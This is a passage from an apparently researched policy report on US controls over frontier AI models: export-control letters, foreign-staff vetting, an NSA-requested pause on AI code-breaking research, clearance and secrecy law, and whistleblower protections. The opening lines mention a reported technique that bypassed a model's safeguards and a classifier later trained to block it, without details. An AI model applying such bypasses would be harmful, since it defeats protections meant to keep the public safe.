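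This is fairly strong evidence that the particular bypass was minor. It doesn't rule out a worse one, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities. That risk would be a reason to restrict who can use the model or to improve its safeguards, but it does little to explain why the company's visa holders should lose access when their American colleagues could keep it.

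#### Two weeks of negotiation

Lutnick partly reversed the order on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. For four days, an Anthropic researcher on a work visa could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but still needed a license for Fable 5 under the terms of the letters.

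The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In his letter, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

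The controls ended only for these two models. Commerce could send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

#### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The legal site Lawfare notes that the Commerce Department can impose such a requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review either and the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). Several House members had already questioned this in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

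The department's legal case is weakest for customers. A person who sends a prompt over the internet sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited also covers only specified countries, but he applied the license requirement worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

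A rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers, and the department could cite this in reply. But export rules generally treat releasing technology differently from giving someone a chance to work it out. For example, they exclude ordinary compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

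Employees who handle the weights are in a weaker legal position than customers. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. A court could therefore rule that chatting with Fable is not an export, and the department could still stop a foreign engineer from working on the model's weights.

### The proposal to bar foreign staff

Before acting against Anthropic, officials considered a much wider restriction that would have barred foreign employees at American AI companies from access to frontier models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as summarized by the law and security publication Just Security. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2.

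OpenAI was among the companies that objected. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which relayed The Information's reporting. He also said OpenAI was still trying to understand what the action against Anthropic meant for the rest of the industry.

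The full text of the proposal is not public, so its effects are hard to estimate. Tarn would have to take 20 of its 100 researchers off frontier work if "foreign" means what it does in export law, and 40 if it means anyone without US citizenship.

Support for restrictions continued after the June dispute. In October, Humans First, a conservative group that wants stronger limits on AI, published a platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Visa restrictions could keep researchers from reaching an American company, whatever access it was willing to give them.

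### Technology control plans and graduated vetting

Aircraft makers, chip companies and universities have employed foreign nationals around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see what and under which conditions. Official guidance on deemed exports lists six elements for these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

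Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that frontier AI companies should adopt these plans instead of excluding foreign staff. The part on logging access would need to change, because a language model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. An aircraft maker can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI company would have to log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs.

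The proposed vetting depends on what a person could do with their access:

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities | Also review travel, contacts and financial ties involving certain countries |
| Copy raw weights or disable safeguards | Also require a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines |

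Screening people by their level of access fits the risk better than screening them by nationality. A US-born engineer who can copy a model's weights could do more harm than a German researcher who can only send it prompts, but a nationality rule would require screening only for the German researcher.

But the middle level might be very large. It could include most of Tarn's team, since frontier researchers routinely query unreleased models. The review of contacts would also affect immigrants more. The arms export rules the proposal draws on treat continuing contact with a country's nationals as a possible warning sign, and a researcher with parents in Shanghai will have plenty of it. Much would depend on whether the reviewer treats a weekly call home as a sign of risk or as normal family life.

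Vetting can't remove every legal barrier. Each deemed-export license application covers one person and includes their résumé. While it is pending, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work. Under the separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so an AI company might have to exclude them from some tests of a model's weapons-related abilities, though not from other work on the model.

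OpenAI vetted staff more strictly and restricted access to sensitive information in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). The changes reportedly accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Stricter vetting would do little to prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation, because an outsider can do it through an ordinary account.

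### California law and the government's offer

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy.

These protections are useful against a false or careless report, but they create a problem for counterintelligence because a hostile agency could learn from the report what investigators know and how they found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence.

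NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, may offer a way around this problem. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists help with personnel vetting among the purposes, alongside sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centers. Just Security suggests one version in which officials would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access.

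A company that got such a recommendation would avoid commissioning its own report. But an employee who lost access because of it might never learn the reason or be able to correct a mistake. Without the evidence, the manager would also find it hard to question a recommendation like "do not give this person the weights". Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the California requirements for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. That would be more open, because legislators would have to define which jobs justify weaker protections.

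The 120 days ended on October 3. It is unclear whether any company has used a partnership to vet its staff, and neither the companies nor the agencies would have much reason to announce it. The commitments Anthropic published on June 30 covered model testing, information sharing and joint research, but not personnel. Anthropic might also have been wary of letting the Pentagon assess its employees while the two were in litigation.

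### Offices abroad

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research organization, has its headquarters in London. A British, French or Indian researcher there is a foreign person under American export law, so an order like the one in June could affect a far larger share of that office than of a team in California.

Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, companies could need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems, whether they work inside or outside the United States. The June order also covered exports by destination, so sending the weights from California to a London server would need a license even if only Americans used them there.

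The Commerce Department could exempt a company's own staff, as it did for Mythos 5 on June 26. The quoted exemption covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees", including those outside the United States. But companies often employ overseas staff through a local subsidiary, and the exemption didn't make clear whether those staff count as employees of the American parent. Google would want that settled before relying on similar wording.

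An order would be harder to apply to a model that Google had developed partly in Britain, because officials would first have to establish that American export law covered the technology. Google could avoid the problem by moving sensitive work to California, but many of the people who do it would need American visas. It could also do more of the work in London from the start, which would run against the policy's aim of keeping frontier AI under American control.

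### Does exclusion protect secrets or drive people away?

The security case for restricting foreign staff rests on how much damage one person can do. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights can give a rival a model that was enormously expensive to develop, and the company can't undo the theft. A foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives or offer the employee a prestigious job at home. Citizenship is quick to check, whereas vetting might miss this kind of pressure, particularly if it begins after hiring.

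Nationality is a crude test of security risk. A nationality rule would exclude a Canadian on a visa, but not a naturalized citizen whose parents live in China or an American who sells secrets for money. The security argument is therefore much stronger for closely checking the few people who can copy model weights than for banning everyone on a temporary visa.

Opponents argue that exclusion would send researchers to America's competitors. The best evidence on departures is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). They took 100 researchers from a 2019 NeurIPS sample who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked at US institutions, then looked up where each worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere.

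Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed long term. That rate held up through visa delays, a pandemic, and a series of prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government, but official suspicion did not lead to a mass departure.

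A few departures can still matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after completing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best with freely downloadable weights. His case doesn't strongly support either side of the debate over restrictions. Supporters could cite him as proof that the United States trains its competitors, but he got much of his training at a university, where limits on access to company models would not have applied. Opponents could cite him as the kind of person the country should try harder to keep, but his reasons for leaving may have been personal.

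Arrivals give more cause for concern than departures. Chinese-educated researchers made up 29 percent of the NeurIPS sample in 2019 and 47 percent in 2022. Those working at American institutions made up about 16 percent of the sample in both years, estimated by multiplying the American institutions' share of the sample by the Chinese-educated share of their researchers. By this rough calculation, nearly all the growth happened outside the United States, mostly in China, and the proportion of Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States fell from over half to about a third.

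American restrictions may have contributed to that fall, but China's AI industry also grew quickly and could offer good jobs at home. None of these figures isolates the effect of limiting access to frontier models, and all of them predate the June directive. Losing that access might also affect researchers differently from visa delays. A researcher may accept a long visa wait to work on the most advanced models, but has much less reason to wait if the job no longer includes them.

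China has reportedly tried to hold on to its researchers more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The American measures instead limit what foreign researchers may use at work. If both governments tightened their rules, a Chinese researcher might find it hard to leave for an American company and, on arrival, be unable to use its best models.

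## Can the government require clearances for private AI research?

The clearances described so far are for government work, but in late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering requiring them for people at AI companies who study how to break encryption, even when the company conceived and funded the research itself. No general law lets the government impose this on private research, although a special law for nuclear weapons data comes close. But three leading companies have reportedly paused such work at the NSA's request, so the agency may be able to get much of what it wants without legal authority.

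### The cryptography pause

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, bank logins and much else online. Specialists test an encryption method by trying to break it, and trust it more the longer it survives. In July 2026 Anthropic published weaknesses that its Mythos Preview model had helped find in a candidate for a future encryption standard and in a simplified version of a common cipher. The weaknesses did not affect software in use, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*.

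Anthropic handled these findings in the usual way for the field. It told the candidate's designers in June, briefed government and industry partners, and coordinated publication with a mailing list run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards. It also asked, without answering, how researchers should react if a model finds a flaw with an immediate real-world impact.

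Officials and companies were already discussing something close to that in private. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it.

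Anthropic's AI-powered cryptography research has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. OpenAI also paused its research, but Reuters gave no date. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a New York Times story, reports that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

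The pause may have been only partial. On November 30, in the second month of its reported pause, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. Outside cryptographers found the research interesting but not a threat to encryption in use. Anthropic might have finished the work before the pause, or the NSA's request might not have covered it. VandeHei was also unsure whether every company had complied.

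On December 2 the NSA publicly advised owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither announcement identified the affected cryptographic methods. Eight technology companies endorsed the faster move, Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, but even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

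On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates. Both were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

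The statement did not mention a pause. The companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so some testing may be continuing. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is an odd choice if they had willingly stopped their own research.

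Reuters reported the next day that the NSA had sent the companies a set of proposed rules. The rules might:

- require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry;
- limit how far commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption;
- give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking finding.

The reports of the pause and the rules rely on anonymous sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces parts of the story to The Information, The New York Times, Axios and Reuters. Coverage by several outlets makes the story more credible than a single leak would be, although the outlets may share some sources.

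### Who owns a discovery?

Executive Order 13526 normally doesn't cover a company's private research, because the government doesn't own, control or commission it. The order also protects basic scientific research from classification if it is "not clearly related to the national security", but that wouldn't help a company studying how to break widely used encryption.

Under the 2006 edition of the NISPOM, a contractor that discovered something sensitive on its own was supposed to protect the information and ask the interested agency to decide whether it was classified. But the agency could classify the information only if the discovery incorporated classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

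Suppose Jonas, the German researcher at the fictional Tarn AI, uses the company's public model to find a flaw in an encryption standard. Tarn paid for the model, the computers and Jonas's time. If Tarn reports the flaw to the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis and refuse to show it to Jonas. But Tarn's report does not by itself make his notes government property.

The answer might be different if his colleague Maria had made the discovery after reading a classified NSA paper on the same standard. Her finding might incorporate what she read, and even she might find it hard to tell her own ideas from the paper's. An agency could therefore extend its control over private research by briefing the researchers. They would gain useful knowledge but would have to sign a secrecy agreement, and might later need permission to publish work they thought was their own.

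Something like a clearance requirement may already exist. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, wrote that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the undisclosed findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers if they speak. He did not publish the terms they accepted, so it is unclear whether these are government secrecy agreements or promises to the companies.

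Government lawyers might argue that a company puts its findings under government control when it agrees to let the NSA decide who sees them. That argument seems weak, because the order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information. A president could rewrite that definition. But an executive order mainly directs the executive branch, so the government would still need a law or an agreement to punish a company that has no duty to follow the order.

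### Contracts and voluntary agreements

The simplest way for the government to require clearances is to pay for the research. If the NSA hired Anthropic to look for weaknesses in encryption, the results would be produced for the government, so the agency could classify them. Everyone on the project would then require a clearance and a need to know. But Anthropic would have to agree to the contract, which would not cover a separate project that the company paid for itself.

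The government can also ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, as it reportedly did this autumn. This is faster than writing a regulation and lets both sides keep the terms private. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the companies had "committed" in a White House Accord to act responsibly. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement unless it has signed something enforceable, and the arrangement does not bind universities, small startups or companies in China.

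Even a willing company would have trouble requiring clearances for private research. Tarn could not request a clearance for Maria, however sensitive her private project was, unless the NSA gave it a classified contract or the government changed the rules.

The wait for a clearance is also a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. If a contractor's employee entered the clearance process in early December 2026 and it took the average 243 days for Top Secret, they would get an answer in August 2027, after that deadline. The NSA could rely on people who already hold clearances, but many of the best cryptographers at AI companies may not have one.

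### Export controls and invention secrecy

Export controls apply to private research, and they already cover some tools for defeating encryption and the technology for developing them. The Commerce Department could restrict a company from sending such technology abroad or showing it to an employee on a work visa. But these rules depend on nationality and immigration status, so they could not require an American engineer to get a clearance.

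The rules also exclude published information and "fundamental research". The latter covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company that promises the NSA to keep its methods secret may therefore lose the exclusion, which could bring its research under export controls.

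Limits on customers would be harder to base on these laws. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that it is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Even if it does, an American customer would not be a foreign person. AI companies can set such limits in their own terms of use, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding technical safeguards. The government might simply ask them to go further.

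The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is closer to what the NSA wants, because it lets the government stop private inventors from disclosing their work. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An applicant who violates it faces up to two years in prison. Applicants may claim compensation for losses the order causes.

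A company can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. It would often have little reason to apply, because no one can patent a mathematical result as such. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order under the act on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months when he and the university protested.

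### The special rule for nuclear weapons data

Congress gave the government power over privately produced information about nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" by subject, regardless of who paid for the work. The term covers data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the government's reading, it is classified as soon as someone thinks of it, without any official decision.

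In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify parts of the Australian company Silex Systems' laser process for enriching uranium as Restricted Data. People who work with such data need an access authorization, the department's version of a clearance. If Tarn's public model produced a new nuclear weapon design without government help, the department could say that Tarn's uncleared researchers already held Restricted Data.

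Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography or AI. It could, but it would have to define the subject, which is much harder for code-breaking than for bomb design because number theory has many uses besides breaking codes.

The Defense Production Act might support a requirement to report findings. The Biden administration used the act in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report safety test results for their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the law remains. But a requirement to report a finding to the NSA would not oblige a company to keep it secret from everyone else.

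The proposals therefore need different legal support:

| Proposed rule | Most plausible basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances for sensitive cryptography work | A classified contract | A company can decline the contract |
| Limits on customers | The companies' own terms and safeguards | Users can turn to models from other suppliers |
| First look for the NSA | Voluntary agreement, or perhaps the Defense Production Act | Seeing a finding first does not give the agency power to stop its publication |

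### Free speech

Any rule that stopped a researcher from publishing would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that prevent publication instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Those documents came from the government's own files, and the government's claim would be weaker if the author had produced the information without its help.

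The government has won such a case only briefly. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. An NSA order covering cryptography would have less support, because no such law would back it and most encryption flaws are less harmful than a hydrogen bomb.

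Two court rulings about encryption software also favor researchers. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, challenged the export rules that required him to get a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, though it recognized that the government may have more power to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

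The distinction between conduct and speech matters here because a clearance rule might restrict the research instead of the publication. Government lawyers could argue that using a model to analyze an encryption method for a week is conduct, like running a laboratory experiment, and that anyone may still write about the results. A cryptographer could answer that most of the "experiment" is mathematical reasoning, and that a rule against reasoning about a subject is hard to distinguish from a rule against speaking about it. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's work counts as its operator's speech.

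People can also agree to give up some of their freedom to speak. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. An AI researcher who signed a similar promise to get access to classified cryptography would have few grounds to object later, even if the government could not impose that duty on an outsider.

It is less clear how voluntary a company's agreement has to be. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. None of the reports says that the NSA threatened anyone. But the NSA is part of the Department of War, which has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the company's exclusion from defense work. Anthropic had obvious reasons to cooperate even without a threat, which would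 make coercion hard to prove.

### Earlier disputes over cryptography

The government has tried to control private cryptography before, and mostly failed. It had an effective monopoly on the subject until academics began developing strong methods in the 1970s, according to Signal's *ndss keynote*. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that in 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned conference organizers that presenting certain papers might lead to prosecution under arms export law. Around 1980 a group of academics and officials worked out a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to reject its advice. Some sent papers, the agency rarely asked for changes, and the practice faded. In the 1990s the government turned to export controls on encryption products, according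 to CIRSD, a foreign policy think tank. But strong encryption was already spreading abroad, American companies complained of lost sales, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the controls. Voluntary review lasted while the NSA asked little of researchers. The agency is now asking for much more, but only a few American companies have the strongest models, which makes them easier to persuade than hundreds of independent mathematicians.

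### Should the government decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government should require clearances for private AI research, at least when it involves encryption. On a podcast that aired on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue." He considers encryption a special case because the government's interest is so strong, and he thinks the government is right to decide how companies do this work and who can see the results, and when.

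There is a good argument for his position. A company that finds a serious flaw can't fix the world's software by itself, and publishing the details too soon could help attackers before banks and hospitals have upgraded. The NSA has experts who can judge how bad a flaw is, and it has contacts with the people who run sensitive systems. This time the NSA also told the public to upgrade, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

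But Altman runs a company that sells to the government and wants its goodwill. A company also loses little by endorsing limits on research that brings in hardly any revenue, especially if its main rivals accept the same limits.

Many cryptographers and security experts disagree with him. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that the limits could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more vulnerable, because fewer people would be looking for flaws to fix. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found similar opposition from large companies and independent experts.

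The joint statement supports the objection about foreign rivals. If researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, another company with a comparable model could probably do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates describe general ability, not skill at code-breaking, and Chinese companies may not be working on the same problems. Still, a pause of many months would be hard to defend if the estimates are even roughly right.

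A shorter delay could be useful because even a few months of secrecy would let companies replace some vulnerable systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to do. It would not protect the encrypted information that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting to read later. The evidence supports keeping the details of a serious attack secret for a limited time much more strongly than it supports stopping the search for other attacks.

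The clearance proposal poses a particular problem for foreign researchers. A source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The rare authorization that lets a non-citizen see classified information excludes intelligence and communications security material, so it might not help them. Tarn could then have to ask Maria to finish a proof that Jonas started and understands best, because Jonas could not read the new pages.

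Some critics also distrust the NSA's reasons. The agency protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, and keeping a flaw secret can help it break in. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses the companies found, and says only people with access to classified information can answer that. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process leans toward secrecy and probably doesn't apply to flaws in the mathematics. If the NSA gets a first look at private findings, a deadline for telling NIST and affected companies would reduce the risk that it keeps them secret. It is unclear whether the proposal includes one.

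#### What is still unknown

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends its proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, but it does not grant clearances. The NSA could refuse to share information with a company that ignored the rules, but it may not be able to do more without help from Congress or another agency.

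The rule's scope may matter even more. "Sensitive cryptography work" could mean direct attacks on encryption in use today, which might involve a dozen specialists at each company, or it could mean any research that makes a model better at the relevant mathematics. In their December 2 statement, the NSA and its partners linked the risk for encryption to the models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. If Jonas trains Tarn's model to prove theorems in number theory, he may also make it better at breaking codes, even if his work never mentions them. A rule broad enough to cover him might apply to much of the company's research staff.

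It is just as unclear how the rules would treat customers. A bank might want to use an AI model to check its encryption for mistakes, and a student might want help with an exercise about a 1970s cipher. Safeguards that block both requests would be easy to build, but they would make the models less useful to people trying to protect systems. Reuters could not establish how widely the NSA plans to apply any of the rules.

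### Biology and AI research itself

Biology is an obvious next candidate for secrecy. A description of how to make a virus spread more easily could do more harm than an encryption flaw, and no one can take it back once it is public. Researchers can publish an encryption flaw after people replace the vulnerable methods, but there may be no comparable fix for a dangerous virus, so officials might want to keep the finding secret indefinitely.

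In January 2012, leading flu researchers also agreed to a voluntary pause in certain experiments on making bird flu more transmissible, after a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on the subject. The pause was announced as 60 days but lasted about a year. The board later changed its mind, and both journals published the papers. The pause in cryptography could also drag on if nobody sets an end date.

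Biology offers a better legal model than cryptography. Under a 2002 law, people who want access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, must pass an FBI background check, even if they work in a private laboratory with no government money. Unlike a clearance, the check doesn't require citizenship, and it looks for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal record, rather than judging the person's general reliability. It controls access to a physical substance and leaves researchers free to discuss the science.

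The argument for controlling code-breaking could easily extend to AI research itself. If the NSA may restrict a finding because it would help an adversary break encryption, it could use the same reason to restrict a training method that produces models able to make such findings. The agency already examines some unreleased models. But AI companies would have much stronger reasons to resist. Training methods are central to their business, and better models would keep arriving, so the danger would never pass and the restrictions could never end.

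Congress might be able to require background checks for people who can copy the weights of the most capable models, somewhat as it does for people with access to dangerous pathogens. What the rule covered would be clearly defined, and it would restrict speech less than a ban on sharing ideas. A law that required a clearance to discuss how to train a better model would be much harder to defend in court, because researchers would need the government's permission to talk to each other about their own work.

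## What can companies and their staff no longer say in public?

A researcher with a clearance promises never to share classified information with anyone who isn't authorized to have it, and may have to let officials review some of their writing before publishing it. But much of what outsiders can't learn about frontier models isn't classified. Companies keep some of it as trade secrets and withhold other details that might help an attacker. Officials also withhold unclassified documents that they could release at any time.

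### A promise for life

Every newly cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. Signers agree to check that anyone they give classified information to is authorized to receive it, and to ask an official whenever they are unsure whether something is classified. The agreement covers classified information that is spoken or unmarked, as well as marked documents.

The duty to keep classified information secret lasts until the government releases the person in writing. It stops applying to a particular fact once officials declassify that fact, but a leak doesn't declassify anything. Suppose a newspaper printed a Secret detail about the model that the fictional Tarn AI adapted for military planners. Any reader could discuss the detail, but Maria, a cleared researcher at Tarn, could not confirm or correct it.

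Someone who breaks the agreement can lose their clearance, and usually their job with it. The government can also claim any money they earned from the disclosure. In serious cases, prosecutors can charge them under the Espionage Act, which can carry up to ten years in prison per count.

### Review before publication

The duty to submit manuscripts for review comes mainly from the agreement people sign for access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Form 312 doesn't impose it. People who sign the SCI agreement must submit anything that contains SCI, might derive from it or describes activities related to it before showing it to anyone without access. The agency has 30 working days to answer. Some intelligence agencies expect people to submit even their résumés.

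Companies face a similar rule. Under the NISPOM, a contractor may not publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without the review that the contract requires. Tarn therefore can't announce how well its model answers questions about supply until its customer agrees, even if the result is unclassified.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States*. Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for review, which he had promised to do. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that breaking the promise was enough for the government to take his profits. It added in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express agreement.

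Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified material, not criticism or embarrassing facts. An author can ask a court to overrule them, but judges defer heavily to agencies on what would harm national security. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former officials who argued that the whole review system was vague and slow.

John Bolton's memoir shows how review can go wrong. In 2020, after months of changes, the official reviewing it concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then started a second review, and the government sued to stop the book. A judge refused to block it because copies were already in circulation, though he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements. The government dropped the suit a year later. Most AI researchers write nothing so politically charged, but a delay of several months would hurt them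 more, because a machine learning result can be out of date by then.

Maria can still publish a training method that she developed on Tarn's public model with invented data, if Tarn is willing to reveal it. Her clearance doesn't give the government control over all her ideas. The case is less clear if she improved the method after watching it fail on Secret records, because her choice of which failure to study might reveal something about what the records contain. She would be wise to ask for a review even if every number in the paper came from public data.

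She also can't fully take part in public arguments about her own work. If a critic claimed that Tarn's model gave planners dangerous advice, and she knew from classified logs that it hadn't, she could not share the evidence. She would have the same problem if Tarn's executives praised the model and she knew they were wrong.

### Reporting wrongdoing

A clause in Form 312 preserves employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. The clause doesn't let employees give classified details to anyone who isn't authorized to receive them.

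Federal law bars Department of War contractors from firing or demoting employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with a contract, including violations of law, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial dangers to public health or safety. Employees may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the official overseeing the contract, law enforcement, or a manager responsible for investigating. Anyone who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the department's inspector general. A separate law protects employees of intelligence agency contractors.

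Contractors and officials who do intelligence work also have a special route to Congress. They can take an "urgent concern", but not a disagreement over public policy, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

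| If Maria reports to | May she include classified details? | Does the law protect her job? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's manager responsible for investigations | Only if the manager is cleared and needs to know | Yes |
| The Department of War's inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | Yes |
| A member of Congress | Only if the member is authorized to receive them | Yes, if the disclosure is lawful |
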